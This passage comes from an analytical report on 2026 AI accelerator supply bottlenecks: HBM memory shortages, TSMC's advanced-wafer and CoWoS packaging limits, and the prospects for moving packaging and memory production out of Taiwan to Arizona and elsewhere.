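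The delays may have reached Nvidia's customers. In November, *엔비디아 루빈 공급망 '이중 병목'설…삼성·SK HBM4에 두산 기판 소재까지* (이, 2026) described reports that problems with both HBM supply and substrate yields would delay large Rubin shipments to the first half of 2027. Nvidia announced the same week that deliveries had begun (권, 2026, *"엔비디아 '루빈' 전환에 삼성·하닉 성장 기회…중국 규제는 변수"*), which is consistent with the reported delay if the first deliveries are small.

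### Why the makers don't simply build more

Memory companies have gone bankrupt by building too much. There were more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s and there are now three main ones, a decline CNAS attributes to repeated booms and busts. High prices encourage everyone to build at once, and the factories open together a few years later, often after demand has cooled. The last bust came after the pandemic, after customers had ordered the same chips twice to be sure of getting them. The makers were losing money in 2023 and 2024 and cut their investment in new factories, just as demand for AI chips took off.

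The memory companies don't lack money now. SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62.8 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, which was 80% of its revenue. It plans to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for the year (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). Epoch AI mentions reports that customers have offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and lithography machines.

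SK Hynix is still hedging. It will build the shells of its new factories early but open the clean rooms in phases and install tools as demand requires (권 and 박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*). This is sensible for the company, but a finished building may add little supply for a while.

Prices are another reason for the makers to hesitate over HBM in particular. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* describes HBM as selling at close to the price of conventional DRAM. If so, and if HBM needs three to four times the wafers per gigabyte, a wafer of ordinary DRAM brings in three to four times as much revenue as a wafer of HBM. 凤凰网's *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026) reports Counterpoint's average DRAM price for the third quarter as $1.90 per gigabit, or about $15 per gigabyte, which is also the price Epoch AI assumes for the HBM in a B200.

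This helps explain SK Hynix's shift back toward ordinary DRAM. The shift should be temporary, since TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) forecasts a sharp rise in HBM prices in 2027.

### When the shortage might end

Epoch AI expects the memory bottleneck to last through 2027. *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites industry forecasts of shortages through at least 2027 and notes that a new memory factory costs $15–20 billion and takes several years to build. Counterpoint expects most of the new factories to start production only in 2028. SK Hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030, the longest of these forecasts.

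The forecasts for 2027 are fairly safe because they are based mainly on construction schedules. A factory that opens in 2028 can't ship memory in 2027, no matter how high prices go.

Forecasts for 2030 depend on demand, and SK Hynix has an obvious interest in sounding confident about it. The company does have some hard evidence, since long-term agreements with 14 customers, backed by deposits, cover more than half its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Including orders still under negotiation, it considers its output effectively sold out through 2029. It also says customers want more than twice the HBM it can supply, but that figure may overstate demand because customers who expect to receive only half of what they request have good reason to request more than they need.

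The shortage could also end well before 2030 if a few very large buyers scale back their plans. CSIS reports that OpenAI's 2025 agreements covered up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, about 40% of world output.

### Where HBM comes from

Samsung and SK Hynix make their HBM in South Korea. Samsung stacks and packages it in South Chungcheong province, and SK Hynix's main sites are in North Chungcheong and Gyeonggi. SK Hynix expects its newest plant, M15X in Cheongju, to reach full capacity by the end of 2026. The two companies' combined share of HBM revenue rose from 79% to 83% over the year in Counterpoint's table, so supply became slightly more concentrated in South Korea, even though it was divided more evenly among companies.

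Micron is an American company, but it makes its HBM largely in Asia. It produces the DRAM in Hiroshima, Japan, and in Taiwan, where it also stacks and tests HBM at Taichung. An interruption in Taiwan would therefore disrupt the supply of memory as well as packaging.

HBM4 increases the memory supply's dependence on Taiwan. Earlier base dies were simple enough for the memory makers to produce on their own DRAM lines, but HBM4's faster interface benefits from a logic process. SK Hynix has TSMC make its HBM4 base dies. Samsung uses its own 4 nm process. Its next version, HBM4E, also uses that process and has reportedly passed Nvidia's tests, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *NVIDIA-minősítést kapott a Samsung HBM4E memóriája* (2026). Micron makes its own base die for HBM4 but has chosen TSMC for HBM4E. Samsung is the only one of the three that can make a complete stack of either generation without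 TSMC or a site in Taiwan.

### Logic wafers become scarce too

Until late 2025, logic was the easiest of the three inputs to get. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used about 7% of the world's advanced logic wafers (5 nm and below) in 2024 and 10% in 2025. Another Epoch AI analysis, with different timing assumptions, gives 12% for 2025. Companies making chips for phones and PCs used much of the rest, and an AI company that wanted more wafers could outbid them.

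That became harder as TSMC's lines filled up. CNAS estimates that TSMC was using about 70% of its 3 nm capacity in early 2025 and has been near or even above 100% since late that year. TSMC manages this partly by postponing maintenance.

The four designers use about a tenth of the world's advanced wafers, but they could still face a shortage as they move to 3 nm, where output is smaller. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use the 5 nm family, while Rubin and Google's latest TPU use 3 nm. Epoch AI estimates that the world produced about 3.8 million advanced wafers in 2025, of which only 1.4 million were 3 nm. The four designers used about 380,000 of the total, more than double the year before. If they doubled their use again and moved entirely to 3 nm, and 3 nm output grew by a third, they would need about 40% of that output. Apple alone probably uses more 3 nm wafers than all four did in 2025, and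 CNAS reports that TSMC reserves capacity for such long-standing customers even at lower prices.

CNAS quotes Wei as saying, "The bottleneck is TSMC's wafer supply, not the power consumption." He was comparing wafers with electricity, so the remark doesn't show whether wafers or memory were scarcer. But TSMC had reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity, which is direct evidence that it could have sold more wafers. New logic factories take two to four years to build, and TSMC, like the memory makers, invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022. In April 2026, Wei did not expect supply to catch up with demand before 2027.

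Memory and logic can limit supply at the same time, because designers choose how much memory to put in a chip. When HBM is short, Nvidia can cut the memory per package and build more packages, until it runs out of logic dies instead. The eight-layer stacks reduce memory per package in this way, which makes the 3 nm shortage worse.

The tightest input also differs between companies. Analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million, reportedly because of limited CoWoS capacity, according to CNAS.

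## Moving packaging and memory out of Taiwan

Governments and chip companies want new packaging plants both to increase the supply of AI chips and to make chips that don't have to pass through Taiwan. A new plant can serve one aim without the other. TSMC's packaging plants in Chiayi, in southern Taiwan, help ease the shortage, but a war or blockade could stop them. If TSMC sent scarce packaging tools to Arizona instead, total output would not rise, but less of it would depend on Taiwan.

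### Where Arizona's wafers go

TSMC's first fab in Phoenix has made chips in volume on N4, a 4 nm process, since late 2024, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). Nvidia uses the same process family for Blackwell, and in October 2025 it showed the first Blackwell wafer from Phoenix. But Blackwell dies can't be used until they are mounted next to HBM, and no plant in the United States yet does this with CoWoS.

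Many Arizona-made chips still go to Asia for advanced packaging, according to TrendForce's *TSMC, Amkor Sign 10-Year Arizona Advanced Packaging Pact* (2026). There is no published figure for the share, but it is probably close to 100% for AI chips that need CoWoS, because TSMC's Arizona packaging plant is in early construction and Amkor's is due to start production in 2028. The share for the fab's whole output is harder to guess because the fab also makes chips that don't need CoWoS. Apple expects more than 100 million of these from Phoenix in 2026, for products such as the iPhone and Apple Watch.

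Freight is a small part of the problem. A 300 mm wafer weighs about 130 grams, so 10,000 of them weigh about 1.3 tonnes, and the flight to Taiwan adds a few days to a process that takes four to six months. But if Taiwan's packaging lines stopped, TSMC's Phoenix fab could still make Blackwell wafers but would have nowhere to send them for packaging.

### The agreements with Amkor

TSMC (2024) announced a memorandum of understanding with Amkor that October. TSMC would buy packaging and testing from a plant that Amkor was planning in Peoria, near Phoenix, mainly for customers of TSMC's Phoenix fabs. The companies would choose the packaging processes later, and gave CoWoS and InFO (Integrated Fan-Out) as examples. TSMC uses InFO mostly for phone processors, and Apple had said in 2023 that it would be the Peoria plant's first and largest customer. If the plant used only InFO, it would shorten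 the iPhone's supply chain but package no AI accelerators. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S* (2026) describes the memorandum as a plan to bring CoWoS to Arizona, which is firmer than the memorandum's wording.

In June 2026, TSMC and Amkor signed a 10-year agreement, which Amkor (2026) describes as a framework for TSMC to buy packaging and testing. The announcement gives no process, volume or starting date. Amkor's chief executive, Kevin Engel, promised "a full U.S. supply chain from advanced silicon manufacturing to tested packaged devices". That supply chain would not include the memory, which would still come mostly from South Korea.

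In September Amkor announced a second phase, which would increase the project's clean-room space from 33,000 to about 93,000 square metres and the investment to about $12 billion. It said customer commitments had already exceeded the space in the first phase. That is a good sign of demand, but floor area alone isn't enough to estimate capacity in CoWoS wafers per month, which also depends on the processes Amkor installs.

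### TSMC's own packaging plants

TSMC's packaging plants in Phoenix are a separate project from Amkor's campus. They are part of an investment programme that grew from $165 billion to $265 billion in July 2026. The $165 billion plan had six logic fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre.

In April 2026 TSMC confirmed that it had begun early construction of the first packaging plant, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). TrendForce's June report gives a target of 2029, with capacity for CoWoS and for 3D-IC, which stacks logic dies. The date could change; in December 2025 TrendForce relayed a Taiwanese report that TSMC would convert part of its existing campus because it needed packaging capacity sooner than a new site could provide it.

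It's unclear how many packaging plants the extra $100 billion will pay for. The Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026) lists ten fabs and two packaging plants, so all four additions would be logic fabs. But on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), C.C. Wei said the money would also go to packaging. He expected "four or more" additional plants, fabs and packaging plants combined, and had no firm schedule.

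The logic fabs are further ahead than the packaging plant. TSMC expects 3 nm production at its second Phoenix fab in the third quarter of 2027, according to Wallstreetcn's transcript (2026) of the October earnings call. Even if the packaging plant opens at the start of 2029, Phoenix will have produced 3 nm wafers for more than a year without a TSMC packaging line nearby. The third fab should receive its first tools in September 2027 (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*).

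TSMC broke ground on the fifth fab on 4 December 2026. President Trump said at the ceremony that the Arizona investment was $365 billion, but TSMC told Reuters it was still $265 billion.

### The alternatives

| Project | Process | Disclosed capacity | Status in December 2026 | Volume production |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amkor, Peoria | not settled publicly; InFO and CoWoS are candidates | 93,000 m² of clean room in two phases | phase 1 in construction, phase 2 announced | from 2028 |
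| TSMC, Phoenix, first packaging plant | CoWoS and 3D-IC | none | early construction | by 2029 |
| TSMC, Phoenix, second packaging plant | not disclosed | none | announced | no date |
| Intel, New Mexico and Malaysia | EMIB and others | none | running | already under way |
| Amkor, Gwangju expansion | advanced packaging for AI | none | early construction | no date |
| SK Hynix, Indiana | HBM stacking and testing | none | not yet running | planned for the second half of 2028 |
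| Micron, Idaho | DRAM wafers | none | in construction | first wafers planned for 2027 |

Intel's EMIB (Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge) has the longest production record of the alternatives. It puts small silicon bridges into the package substrate, so it needs no interposer. Intel has used EMIB in its own products since 2017, including processors with HBM. A newer version, EMIB-T, adds vertical connections through the bridges, which improve the power supply to large chips.

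Wei has welcomed EMIB-T as relief for TSMC's packaging lines, but a customer moving a CoWoS design to Intel has to redesign the package around a different substrate and then put it through qualification. In October an analyst asked Wei whether TSMC would take over the work if a competitor failed to deliver, and he gave no direct answer.

Packaging capacity outside TSMC may still be in Taiwan. ASE, the largest outsourced packaging firm, has plants in Malaysia and elsewhere, but its main advanced packaging sites are in Taiwan. Expanding those sites would help Nvidia get more chips but would not protect it from a stoppage on the island.

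Amkor offers packaging outside Taiwan at its plants in South Korea. It has started a new building for AI packaging at its Gwangju campus, according to Evertiq's *Amkor breaks ground on new building in South Korea* (2026). Existing lines may also be able to produce more. Sean (2026) writes in *What Does Amkor Do?* that two programmes for 2.5D packaging, the general term for methods like CoWoS, were still waiting to ramp up in the fourth quarter. Amkor's third-quarter revenue was only 0.2% higher than a year earlier, so the packaging shortage had not yet brought it much extra business.

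Each American memory project moves only part of the process to the United States. In 2024, SK Hynix announced an Indiana plant that would stack and test HBM, but the DRAM wafers would still come from South Korea. Many of the finished stacks would have to go to Taiwan until a US plant is ready to package them.

Micron's Idaho fab would make DRAM in the United States, but that DRAM would be stacked in Asia. Micron plans to bring HBM packaging to the United States later. It does not expect wafers from its New York site until around 2030. Its new HBM packaging plant in Singapore could reduce its reliance on Taichung sooner.

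### If Taiwan's plants stopped

The table shows estimates of how many B200-sized packages each stage could support without Taiwan. For comparison, TSMC's forecast CoWoS capacity at the end of 2026 would be enough for about 2 million a month, before yield losses.

| Stage | End of 2026, packages per month | About 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logic | 75,000–510,000 | more, with 3 nm fabs in Arizona and Japan |
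| Packaging | 0–960,000, leaving out Intel | unknown; depends mainly on Amkor and Intel |
| Memory | about 800,000, using HBM3E | more DRAM, but most HBM4 needs base dies from TSMC |
| Substrates | no usable figure | no usable figure |
| Testing | no usable figure | no usable figure |

The logic figures assume that the first Phoenix fab makes 20,000 wafers a month. TSMC does not publish the number, and its Arizona page gives only "tens of thousands" for the whole campus. Apple probably takes a large part of that output. If its chips average 100 mm², about the size of a phone processor, making 100 million a year takes roughly 15,000 wafers a month. The remaining 5,000 could provide dies for 75,000 to 130,000 B200s a month, based on Epoch AI's range for die yield. The upper end of the table's range requires Apple to give up all its wafers. Phoenix could not make dies for Rubin, because TSMC's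 only working 3 nm fabs are in Taiwan.

Memory would be less of a problem for Blackwell. The 2025 HBM market of $35 billion, at about $15 per gigabyte, is enough memory for a million B200s a month. South Korea's two makers have about four-fifths of the market, so they could support around 800,000 a month. HBM4 is more vulnerable, because only Samsung could keep making it after SK Hynix used up its stock of base dies.

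Packaging is much harder to estimate. The 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month that TrendForce expects from outsourced firms would support 800,000 to 960,000 packages if every line were outside Taiwan. That is very unlikely, if only because ASE is based in Taiwan. There is no public evidence that any line outside Taiwan has qualified for Blackwell's version of CoWoS. Output of new Blackwell packages could therefore be close to zero in the first months of a stoppage, even with wafers and memory available.

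This gives a range of zero to about 510,000 packages a month at the end of 2026, or up to a quarter of what TSMC's lines could handle. I put very little weight on the upper end, which requires several generous assumptions to hold at once. It also assumes enough substrates and testing capacity. Japanese companies such as Ibiden make many of the substrates for AI chips, but Taiwanese suppliers are important too. Much of Nvidia's final testing takes place in Taiwan, and Wei said in July that testers were already in short supply.

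More logic should be available outside Taiwan by 2028, when TSMC plans to start making 3 nm wafers in Japan in addition to those from Phoenix. But there isn't enough data to estimate a range for the number of finished packages, because neither Amkor nor Intel has disclosed how many AI packages its lines could make.

Each 10,000 CoWoS wafers a month at Peoria would support about 160,000 B200-sized packages and equal 4% of the wafer capacity TSMC reportedly plans for 2028. Replacing a quarter of that planned capacity would take 65,000 wafers a month, about as much as TSMC's total capacity at the end of 2025. Amkor is very unlikely to reach that in its first year at Peoria. If the stoppage came early in 2028, Amkor might not have qualified a CoWoS line yet.

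### How much insurance the new plants provide

A small packaging line in Arizona would be worth more than its share of output suggests, because once it works and customers have approved its packages, Amkor or TSMC can expand it by adding tools. That is much faster than starting from an empty site. The line would also help in a partial disruption, such as an earthquake that closes one Taiwanese plant for a few weeks. But it would have little spare capacity in a shortage, so some customers would have to give up their production slots to others.

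TSMC expects its overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points over the next several years, or about $1.6–2.1 billion a quarter at the revenue it forecasts for the last quarter of 2026. TSMC can afford this, but the cost helps explain why it ties its Arizona schedule to customer demand.

TSMC is building more plants in Taiwan than abroad. In October Wei said it would build 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants there over the next several years and five or six overseas. That would put about 70% of the new plants in Taiwan, although plants differ in size. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona* forecasts that Arizona will have about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and below once all the announced fabs are complete, but it gives no such figure for packaging.

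The packaging gap between Taiwan and Arizona may remain large. TSMC's Chiayi site alone would have at least twice as many packaging plants as the company has specifically announced for Arizona. *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) lists four plants at Chiayi, with one in mass production, one preparing to start and two to follow. The Next Web's *TSMC breaks ground on more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi* lists five, with two running and three to come.

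Taiwan also has the engineers and suppliers who get new processes working. TSMC began volume production at 2 nm there in late 2025 and aims to do so in Arizona by the end of the decade. A Phoenix fab could keep running for some time without help from Taiwan, but it would probably struggle to introduce a new process or fix a serious yield problem.

TSMC is now considering Texas as well. A filing describes a $22.6 billion campus in Brazos County that would start producing chips at 2 nm or below in 2031 (Downing, *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*, 2026). The state comptroller has backed TSMC's application for a tax incentive, and the local school district will hold a hearing on 10 December (KXXV, *Texas comptroller backs TSMC bid for state incentive*, 2026). The incentive would save TSMC an estimated $354 million in school taxes, but the company is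 still evaluating the investment (GeekRadar, *Why a Texas school district has a say*, 2026).

Wei also said in October that TSMC was discussing using capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory, on the condition that TSMC runs the plant. Both projects could increase American production of logic wafers, which would need still more packaging outside Taiwan.
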